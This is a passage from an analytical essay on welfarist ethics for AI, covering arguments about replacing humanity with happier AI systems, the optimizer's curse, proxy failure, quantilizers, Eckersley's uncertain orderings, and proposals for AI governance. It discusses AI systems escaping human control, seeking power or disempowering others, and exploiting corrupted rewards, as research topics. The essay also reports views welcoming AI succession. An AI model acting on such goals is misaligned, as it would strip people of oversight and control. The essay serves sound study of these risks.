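Hong rejects the conclusion and asks which welfarist theories can avoid it. Total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and prioritarianism all accept step 1. If a prioritarian score adds up the square roots of individuals' welfare, a human at 9 contributes 3 and ten super-beneficiaries at 900 each contribute 300 in total. Even if welfare above the highest human level counted for nothing, the ten would still outscore the one human, because there are more of them. Maximin also prefers the final world,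 because the worst-off individual there is far better off than any human.

Hong claims in his abstract that every existing welfarist theory would give everything to the AI systems, but strong person-affecting views, which he surveys, are an exception. On these views, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. A super-beneficiary that never exists isn't worse off for that, so step 1 fails. Hong objects that these views also don't count replacement as worse, because they treat the populations as incomparable.

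The argument is valid, but it assumes a lot about machines. Hong sets aside doubts about whether they can have welfare, though those doubts alone wouldn't change the conclusion. If there is only a 1% chance that AI systems can be happy, but they would then get 1,000 times as much welfare as people from the same resources, their expected welfare is still ten times ours. It matters more whether their welfare would be good or bad. If there is also a 1% chance that they would suffer just as intensely, the two possibilities cancel out, and a utilitarian should give the resources to people.

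### Group prioritarianism

Hong's alternative applies the prioritarian idea to groups. We first add up the welfare within each group, then apply a concave function g to each group's total:

W = g(welfare of the AI group) + g(welfare of the human group)

The more welfare the AI systems have as a group, the less a further gain to them counts. He supports this with cases in which people seem to care about groups. For example, many people would refuse to build a mall that gave 1,000 people a point of welfare each if building it wiped out the last 100 polar bears.

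Let x be humanity's percentage of all resources and y the AI systems' percentage, and suppose they are 1,000 times as efficient as we are. With square roots, we maximise

√(1000y) + √x, where x + y = 100

The best split is y = 1000x, where moving a little from one group to the other doesn't change total welfare. Humanity then gets about 0.1%. If the AI systems are 10,000 times as efficient, humanity gets about 0.01%, which matches the split that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Other curves give very different answers.

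| g | Humanity's share if AI systems are 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| Welfare to the power ¾ | About a ten-millionth of 1% |
| Square root | 0.1% |
| Welfare to the power ¼ | 9% |
| Logarithm | 50% |

Hong's theory therefore gives humanity some share, but barely constrains its size until someone picks the curve. Whether 0.1% is enough depends on what is being divided. A 0.1% share of a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be 100 million stars, while 0.1% of what the Earth can now support would keep about 8 million people alive.

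The answer also depends on what counts as a group. If everyone were in a single group, the theory would become total utilitarianism, and if each individual were a group, it would become ordinary prioritarianism, both of which favour replacement. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, which would put humans and super-beneficiaries in different groups. But he also accepts that two minorities with similar levels of welfare can be distinct groups. AI systems might then form many groups, with different languages and ways of life. With a logarithmic curve, nine AI groups would reduce humans' share from 50% to 10%, and 999 would reduce it to 0.1%. Hong replies that we couldn't put every new AI system in its own group without treating each one completely differently. This is plausible for billions of groups but less so for a few hundred.

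Hong holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so that people can't improve the score by inventing groups. Creating the first super-beneficiaries would then make the world neither better nor worse, but once they existed, letting humanity die out would make it worse. A serious drawback is that if a government turned bald people into a separate group by oppressing them, Hong couldn't conclude from his theory that the world had become worse.

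Hong also describes a small group of extremely happy royals and an enormous group of people whose lives are barely worth living. The enormous group may have the larger total welfare, so with a sufficiently concave g, it can be better to create one more moderately happy royal than to double the welfare of everyone in the enormous group. Hong considers changing how welfare adds up within a group, but is also willing to accept this result for the sake of human survival. He assumes from the start that replacing humanity is wrong, so his theory shows that a welfarist can consistently hold that belief but gives little independent reason to hold it.

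### The case for counting every sentient being

Utilitarians can argue that pain is bad for whoever feels it. If two people are in equal agony, it makes no difference which of them was born abroad or in a later century. If a pig is in the same agony, it is hard to see why its species should make that agony matter less. Newborn babies can't reason or speak, so those abilities don't explain why all humans would count for more than a pig. The same argument applies to a mind that runs on computer chips, if it has the same experiences.

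Our dislike of where impartiality leads is not much of an argument against it. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they would have disliked. People who benefit from a boundary on whose welfare counts are poor judges of whether it is fair, and humans are in that position when they judge whether humans should come first.

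Impartiality requires giving equal weight to equal amounts of welfare. A fish may have much less welfare than a person, so its life need not count equally. But a large enough number of animals could together have more welfare at stake than humanity, even if each has very little. A common estimate is that ten quintillion insects are alive at any time, more than a billion per person. If an insect's welfare is a hundred-millionth of a human's, insects together have about 12 times as much welfare at stake as humanity. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) examines this problem for insects, microbes and AI systems.

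In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) think that writers on the subject tend to avoid the consequences of their principles. They review three recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, and argue that each endorses principles that could give human interests very low priority, then recommends fairly conservative policies. Caution in practice may still be reasonable because, as they point out, we don't know which entities are conscious or how to test for it. It is also much harder to compare a person's welfare with a beetle's than to compare two people's.

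### Ways to limit the conclusion

A designer could adopt a strong person-affecting view and count only effects that are better or worse for someone. Existing people would then have a claim against replacement that merely possible AI systems couldn't outweigh. But the view struggles with Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose exploiting the environment raises present people's welfare from 100 to 110 but leads to a future population with a welfare of 50, while conserving it leads to different people being born, with a welfare of 100. Most of us think we should conserve, yet exploitation makes none of the future people worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise exist. Weaker versions of the view can count the higher future welfare as a separate consideration, but that consideration could also favour replacing people with super-beneficiaries. The strong view also protects only people who already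 exist, so it gives no reason to prefer human descendants to AI ones.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, instead limits impartiality in *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes a moral theory for a world shared with AI. On his view, an agent should weight others' welfare by how much of the agent's own identity they share, so people have more reason to care about their children and communities than about distant machines. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that similarity isn't morally important in itself. If two alien species had equally rich lives, we would have no reason to favour the one with as many limbs as us. He adds that, on Hendrycks's illustrative figures, a person should give her own welfare about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger's. The theory does explain why a parent may save her own child,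 but it relies on the child's likeness to her, and an adopted child might be less like her than a neighbour's child.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, though its effect depends on how we handle it. Suppose a designer is 10% confident in total utilitarianism, under which replacing humanity has a value of +1,000, and 90% confident in a theory under which it has a value of −100. The expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = +10, which favours replacement even though she thinks total utilitarianism is probably false, because the stakes are so much larger under that theory. She could instead divide resources between the theories in proportion to her confidence in each, in which case humanity would keep 90%.

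A constraint against killing people is more direct, but it wouldn't prevent a gradual replacement in which people had fewer children and machines bought up the land. To prevent that, a designer would have to reserve resources or political control for humans. A utilitarian might accept reserving resources, because if AI systems are as efficient as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, setting aside 0.01% of resources for people would sacrifice only about 0.01% of the total welfare available.

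### The dispute over AI companies

The guest essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) claims that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. The forum discussion attributes it to Hendrycks, and Hong wrote most of his paper at Hendrycks's organisation. The essay argues, much as Hong does, that total utilitarianism would favour giving AI systems the future if they could be much happier than us. It also claims that many influential people in AI companies hold or lean towards that theory, and might therefore risk human extinction.

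The philosophical claim is right as a conditional, but it doesn't follow that a utilitarian should be relaxed about extinction now. Commenters on the forum point out that AI systems may be incapable of welfare, or may suffer. A system that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it had, and one commenter notes that these needn't include anyone's well-being, even that of AIs. So a utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy machines still has strong reasons to keep people in charge until someone knows how to build such machines.

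The essay anticipates part of this reply. It reserves its main worry for a case in which the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians who expect AI systems to make better decisions release them anyway. It also says that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life from threats to humans in particular. Someone who uses that distinction can work hard to prevent the first while caring much less about the second, so the commenters' observation that effective altruists worry constantly about extinction doesn't settle the matter. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.)

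The essay bases its factual claim mainly on the friendships, marriages and shared housing that connect senior staff at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism. These ties don't show what anyone believes about replacing humanity, and the essay accepts that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

The essay also quotes writers who seem open to AI control. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. But the essay links both men to Forethought, a think tank, rather than to a company that builds AI models, and acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single person. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), Adelstein treats preventing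 extinction as one part of making AI go well.

The only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He thinks roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect machines to be morally superior to us, and one in twenty because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. The essay presents these as his estimates and cites no survey. Someone can also think machines will be morally better than us without being a utilitarian, and a figure for the whole profession is weak evidence about the leaders of particular companies.

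There is better evidence that some people in AI welcome the replacement of humanity by AI for other reasons. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that some in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. The essay classes this outlook as accelerationism, which values intelligence and growth over welfare.

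Public statements by Anthropic's staff offer limited evidence to the contrary. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreeing with a former colleague who had resigned in alarm. He said that the company's staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Amanda Askell, whom the essay names, co-wrote the constitution that tells Claude not to adopt a fixed moral framework. Observer's *Anthropic Philosopher Amanda Askell Says Claude May Replace Her Job One Day* (2026), published three months before the essay, reports her saying that most of a person's value is intrinsic and doesn't come from work, and that we shouldn't rule out sentience in AI. Staff may be tactful in public, and the essay suggests that companies discourage them from voicing unpopular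 views. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they would trade human survival for greater total welfare would be much stronger evidence than either side has offered.

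## Mistaken objectives, moral disagreement and concentrated power

Even after deciding whose welfare counts, a designer has only estimates of it. A system that searches hard for the highest estimate tends to find options whose benefits it has overestimated. If it makes decisions for a whole country, its mistakes affect everyone, including people who never agreed that it should maximise welfare.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

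Suppose a health ministry's AI system has to pick one of 100 schemes for reducing loneliness, and none of them would do any good. The system estimates each scheme's benefit with a normally distributed random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each estimate is unbiased, but the system picks the highest, which is about 2.5 points on average, so the ministry expects that much benefit from a scheme that has none. This overestimate grows with the number of schemes, from about 0.85 points with three to 4.9 with a million.

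*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Smith and Winkler recalculated some of their results in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) and still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For example, if one scheme is really worth 10 points and the rest are worth nothing, it will nearly always look best, and its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

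When all the schemes are equally useless, the ministry does harm by giving up something worth 2 points to pay for one that looks as if it is worth 2.5, not by picking one scheme over another.

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true benefits of such schemes average m with a standard deviation of τ, the errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

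m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

This correction can change which scheme ranks first. If m is 0 and τ is 1, a familiar scheme with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 has a corrected estimate of 1.2, while an untested scheme with an estimate of 6 and an error of 3 has a corrected estimate of only 0.6. Without the correction, the system would pick the untested scheme, so a hard search favours the options with the least certain estimates. But to make the correction, the designer has to know how much the true benefits vary and how large the errors are, and there may be little evidence about either for an untried policy.

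### Proxies that fail when a system pursues them

Larger trials reduce random error. They don't repair a proxy that stops tracking welfare once a system starts to pursue it.

Suppose talking to an AI companion for h hours a week raises a lonely man's satisfaction rating by h points but changes his welfare by h − h²/8.

| Hours a week | Rise in rating | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
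| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −6 |

If nobody in a trial talked for more than two hours, the rating would look like a good guide to welfare. A system that maximised the rating would then push people to talk well past four hours, the point at which their welfare starts to fall. A million more ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ratings already accurately record what people report.

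A more capable system can therefore do worse than a weaker one with the same objective. If the score is disastrously wrong for one option in 1,000, a system that considers 100 options has about a 10% chance of coming across such an error. One that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and if the error makes the option look best, the system will choose it.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

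Russell's remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask people what they want. Answering takes up people's time, and officials who had to approve 10,000 decisions a day would soon stop reading them.

A machine that is uncertain about welfare can still maximise. If it gives two accounts of welfare a probability of 50% each and can't learn more, it will maximise their average as forcefully as if it were certain that the average was correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that Bayesian learning gives little assurance that an agent will choose good actions unless the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. If every account of welfare the machine considers leaves out something people care about, more evidence won't correct the omission.

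### Quantilizers

Another remedy is to limit how hard the AI searches for the best option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises how Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, defined the quantilizer, an AI that limits its search in this way.

1. Start with a range of actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a competent official would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the imperfect objective.
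3. Keep the top fraction, q, of this distribution, such as the top 10%.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

The AI is at most 1/q times as likely as the official to take any given action. If an action's hidden harm is never negative, the AI's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the official's, which means 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

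For example, an official might be equally likely to draft any of 1,000 plans. The plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each score matches the plan's true value, except that the top-scoring plan also does hidden harm equivalent to 1,000 points.

| How the system picks | Average score | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, like the official | 50 | 0.1% | 49 |
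| From the top half | 75 | 0.2% | 73 |
| From the top 10% | 95 | 1% | **85** |
| From the top 1% | 99.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Highest score | 100 | 100% | −900 |

The top 10% works well here, but a designer who could see only the scores would have no reason to stop at 10%. *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism, that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy starting distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error.

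The protection is weaker when the system makes a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and the official would take each with a probability of 10%. She would complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. But if each harmful step also scores highest, a system that picks separately from the top 10% at every step will take all ten. Applying the method to whole plans instead limits the chance of disaster to one in a billion, but the system then has to judge entire plans in advance.

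A quantilizer might also hand its work to an ordinary maximiser. MIRI replies that it will rarely do so if such delegation is rare in the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it builds new agents. Both points can be right, because the risk depends on the starting distribution. If officials regularly commission software that maximises a target, a system based on their behaviour may do the same.

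*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the method to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The agent visits every situation once, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeded some threshold and stays there. If 100 situations exceed the threshold and the signal is false in five of them, the agent has a 5% chance of settling in one of those five. An agent that went to the situation with the highest observed reward might pick a false one. But a government can't try every possible policy once to see how it scores, because some would do permanent damage.

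Even when a quantilizer works, it gives up the best plans along with the worst. It will almost never select a plan that no official would think of, although finding such plans is one reason to want a powerful planner.

### Eckersley's uncertain orderings

These remedies still assume that there is a single correct ranking for the machine to approximate. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes. He bases this on Arrhenius's theorems in population ethics, whose proofs produce a cycle in which every outcome is worse than some other.

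A small circle needs only three futures.

- **Small:** 10 billion people at a welfare level of 8.
- **Mixed:** the same 10 billion at 8.1, plus 990 billion others at 0.01.
- **Large:** a trillion people at 0.1.

The steps that lead to the repugnant conclusion make Mixed seem at least as good as Small, and Large at least as good as Mixed. Yet Small seems better than Large, so no complete and consistent ranking can fit all three judgements.

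Eckersley considers several possible solutions. One is to set an exchange rate between total and average welfare, for example by adding the average to the total divided by 10 billion. Small then scores 8 + 8 = 16 and Large scores 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, so Small ranks higher, which seems right. But two trillion people at 0.1 would score 20.1, more than Small, because the total grows with the population and eventually outweighs the average.

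Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem either. Supervisors who compare the futures two at a time will give the same three inconsistent answers, and a system that produces one complete ranking must contradict at least one of those answers. Eckersley adds that methods that pool the preferences of existing people may give future people too little weight.

He proposes two alternatives. One is a partial ordering, which lets the system leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that the system cannot leave only the most difficult comparison open. If it accepts that Mixed is at least as good as Small, and Large at least as good as Mixed, then Large must be at least as good as Small, which settles that comparison. In any circle of this kind, the system has to leave at least two judgements unsettled.

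His other alternative is to give each judgement a probability. At least one judgement in the circle must be false, whatever the correct ranking is, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With n judgements, the system must therefore give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being false, which is a third or more when there are three.

This bound is looser for longer circles. With 100 judgements, a system could be 99% confident in each. The theorem therefore shows that complete certainty is a mistake, but it may require very little doubt about any particular judgement.

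It is also unclear what a system should do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal, and researching the question further, but admits that none is ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could act when one is sufficiently more likely than the next, and otherwise ask for supervision. But if a hospital has to allocate its only free bed tonight, doing nothing is also a decision, and the supervisor may also be unable to rank the patients.

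Open comparisons can also lead a system to an option it ranks below the one it started with. Suppose it ranks Mixed above Small and leaves the other two comparisons open. It could switch from a plan for Mixed to a plan for Large, and later to a plan for Small, without ever choosing something it ranks as worse than what it had. A designer can prevent this by forbidding the system to choose anything worse than an option it has already given up. The system would then have to keep a record of its past choices.

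Eckersley ends with two conjectures. One is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The other is that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares this with politics, where moral certainty has often accompanied totalitarianism. The comparison is suggestive, but an agent that couldn't decide between two moral theories might still want to take control first and settle the question later, because money, computers and political control are useful for nearly any objective. His exception for threats to many objectives might also cover anyone who could switch the agent off.

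### Preferences that nearly everyone shares

Korinek and Balwit also use a partial ordering, but base it on what people agree about. Members of a society may all prefer A to B and A to C but disagree about how B and C compare. Under Korinek and Balwit's practical definition, an AI system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings that society generally agrees on. They treat rights as a common way to express such partial agreement, since rights protect certain things while leaving people free to disagree about the rest.

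Where people share no preference, this definition doesn't specify what the system should do. Sometimes people agree that its operator should be free to decide, as when a company designs a new product. In other cases, any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit rely on governance to resolve the conflict and establish a norm. Until a norm is established, a system could repeatedly make contentious choices without counting as misaligned.

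These gaps may be large. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as a group grows, so a system that serves all of humanity would have fewer shared preferences to follow than one that serves a club. Many of a global planner's most important decisions may fall within these gaps.

They suggest filling some of the gaps by requiring only near-universal agreement, but this can bring back the circles that Eckersley wanted to avoid. Suppose 20 equal groups rank 20 options. The first group ranks them from 1 to 20, the second from 2 to 20 and then 1, and so on. For each pair of consecutive options, 95% of people prefer the earlier one, and 95% prefer option 20 to option 1. A system that followed every preference shared by 95% of people could not rank the options consistently. Real opinions are rarely arranged so neatly. Requiring unanimity would rule out such circles, but it would let one person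 block any instruction.

Requiring a high level of agreement doesn't protect small minorities either. Korinek and Balwit's example favours this standard because they expect general agreement that active discrimination against minorities is wrong, even if a few people dissent. But if 96% of a country wanted to exclude the other 4% from public housing, the standard would support exclusion unless the country also had a widely shared commitment to equal rights.

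### Imposing a theory on people who reject it

Gabriel argues that even if some moral theory is correct, we shouldn't build it into AI without people's agreement, though a utilitarian might say we should. He doubts that any theory we now have contains the whole truth about morality. He also argues that even if we became confident in one, we couldn't expect to persuade everybody else by evidence and argument.

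Here he follows Rawls, who thought that people reasoning well and in good faith would still disagree about how to live. Designing a powerful system around a single doctrine would therefore impose it on people who had reasonable grounds for rejecting it, and might amount to domination. The problem remains even if the designer divides her confidence among several theories, because other people could reasonably divide theirs differently.

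Gabriel concludes that designers need a fair way to choose principles for AI, and he considers three. They could look for principles that people already support for different reasons, with human rights as the main candidate. They could ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Or they could let people decide through discussion and voting.

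A welfarist can reply that every design imposes something. A system that respects human rights imposes those rights on people who think religious law should override them. Voting imposes majority decisions on the minority, and not building a system leaves people with institutions that many of them never accepted. If we can't avoid imposing something, the welfarist may say, we should at least impose what makes people's lives go best.

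She is right that no design is neutral, but some impose much more than others. A ban on torture leaves most political questions open, whereas a complete social welfare function ranks every pair of options, so maximising it implies an answer on school curricula, Sunday trading and how many children people should have. It also matters whether people can change a design they dislike. Someone who loses a vote can campaign for the next one, but a maximiser would permit another vote only if it predicted that holding one would increase welfare.

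Her case is stronger if she proposes welfare as only one principle among several. Nearly everyone thinks that suffering is bad and that health matters, whatever their religion or philosophy, so this weaker proposal might pass Gabriel's test. People disagree much more about whether welfare is all that matters and whether we should add it up, and designing a maximiser requires an answer to both questions.

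A welfarist can also object that animals and future people can't vote, so citizens may follow a fair procedure and still agree on a policy that treats them badly. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. Appointing representatives for those who can't take part, or making decisions easy to reverse, can reduce this danger, but neither guarantees that voters will care about those who can't vote.

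### The objection to an impartial planner

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make three practical objections to the most ambitious version of the welfarist project, in which a single powerful AI system infers everyone's preferences, estimates humanity's social welfare function and optimises it.

The first objection is that the task would require too much information and computation. Austrian economists such as Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge spread among millions of people, and that markets use it without anybody collecting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that optimal planning under uncertainty is extremely hard and sometimes impossible to compute, while decentralised decisions can take exponentially less computation. This objection is strong against a planner that decides how many shoes to make, but weaker against one that sets a few taxes and leaves the rest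 to markets. A planner could also be useful without finding the best possible plan.

They also argue that an impartial planner is politically infeasible, because building one would conflict with the incentives of every developer that could realistically do it. Even a company with a public-spirited mission has to raise money from investors and obey its home government, and neither has much reason to pay for a machine that counts a stranger abroad as equal to a shareholder or a voter. Governments sometimes build institutions that treat their own citizens impartially, such as public health services, so the objection is most convincing for a planner that serves all of humanity.

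Their last objection is that such a planner would concentrate immense power. They think the history of central planning makes good results unlikely, and expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead. Even if a truly impartial planner is infeasible, a company or government could still build a partial one and call it impartial, and outsiders would find it hard to check the weights it gave to different people. A sincere builder could cause the same problem, like Korinek and Balwit's altruist, who becomes a dictator when she misjudges what society wants.

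Suppose each AI planner has a 5% chance of a serious moral mistake in its design. If one planner serves everyone, there is a 5% chance that everyone suffers from the mistake. If 50 planners each serve 2% of people and fail independently, the expected number of victims is the same, but the chance that all 50 fail is negligible. People can also compare the results and copy whatever works. The advantage shrinks if the developers all use the same data and methods, since they may then make the same mistake.

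Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each with standards negotiated for its role, like those they propose for a general assistant. For example, most users might want a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour such a model, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may fail to agree, in which case designers could try to work out what the parties would have agreed to. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. The difficult cases are systems that do serious harm to others, where disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation. The researchers hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards, and argue that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences. That is plausible,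 but negotiation favours people with good alternatives, as it did when having a car helped Rosa get a better bus timetable. A welfarist can fairly ask what the standards would do for people too poor or too badly organised to bargain.

### A guarantee for government by AI

Berdoz and Wattenhofer take the opposite approach and ask what it would take to trust an AI government. In their picture, reliable methods of alignment replace elections. They define an aligned system as one that always takes the action with the highest expected social welfare, added up over time and discounted. A "probably approximately aligned" policy comes close to this. From any starting point, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

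welfare under the policy ≥ highest achievable welfare − ε

where the designer chooses the small numbers δ and ε.

They prove that such a policy exists by describing one. For each available action, the system uses a model of the world to simulate possible futures and asks a random sample of people how good each would be for them. It uses a social welfare function to combine their answers, looks many steps ahead in the same way, and picks the action with the highest estimated social welfare.

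The proof requires the model to be very accurate. For every situation and every action, the KL divergence between the real probabilities and the model's must be less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible welfare over time. Suppose γ is 0.95 a year and the designer will accept a loss of 5% of R. The limit is then about two billionths. If an event really has a 50% chance of happening, the model has to put that chance between about 49.997% and 50.003%. On the same figures, the system would have to plan more than 150 years ahead and simulate more than ten billion futures for each action it considers.

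The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still govern well, though without the guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions. They also point out that nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without knowing the real probabilities. Their theorem doesn't refute Hayek's objection, because it assumes that the planner already has the kind of knowledge he thought no planner could gather.

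For this reason they also propose a weaker standard. A policy is "safe" if, with high probability, it avoids any action after which even the best possible government could no longer expect to achieve some minimum level of welfare. A designer can apply this standard to any system, even one whose workings she doesn't understand, by blocking every action she can't show to be safe. If her model of the world is poor, she may be unable to show that any action is safe, and the system will then do nothing.

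This would be a useful check on a system that might do irreversible damage, but it only ensures that a good future remains possible. A system could count as safe and still leave people badly off for decades, provided that a better government could still have rescued them.

Both guarantees also assume that the population and its preferences never change, and that people can judge a whole future society from a description. If people came to care more about privacy and less about income, the guarantees would still apply to their old preferences. The proof doesn't determine who chooses the welfare function, who draws the sample of people or who can switch the system off. Voters in a democracy can replace the government if they change their minds, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee doesn't provide a substitute for that power.
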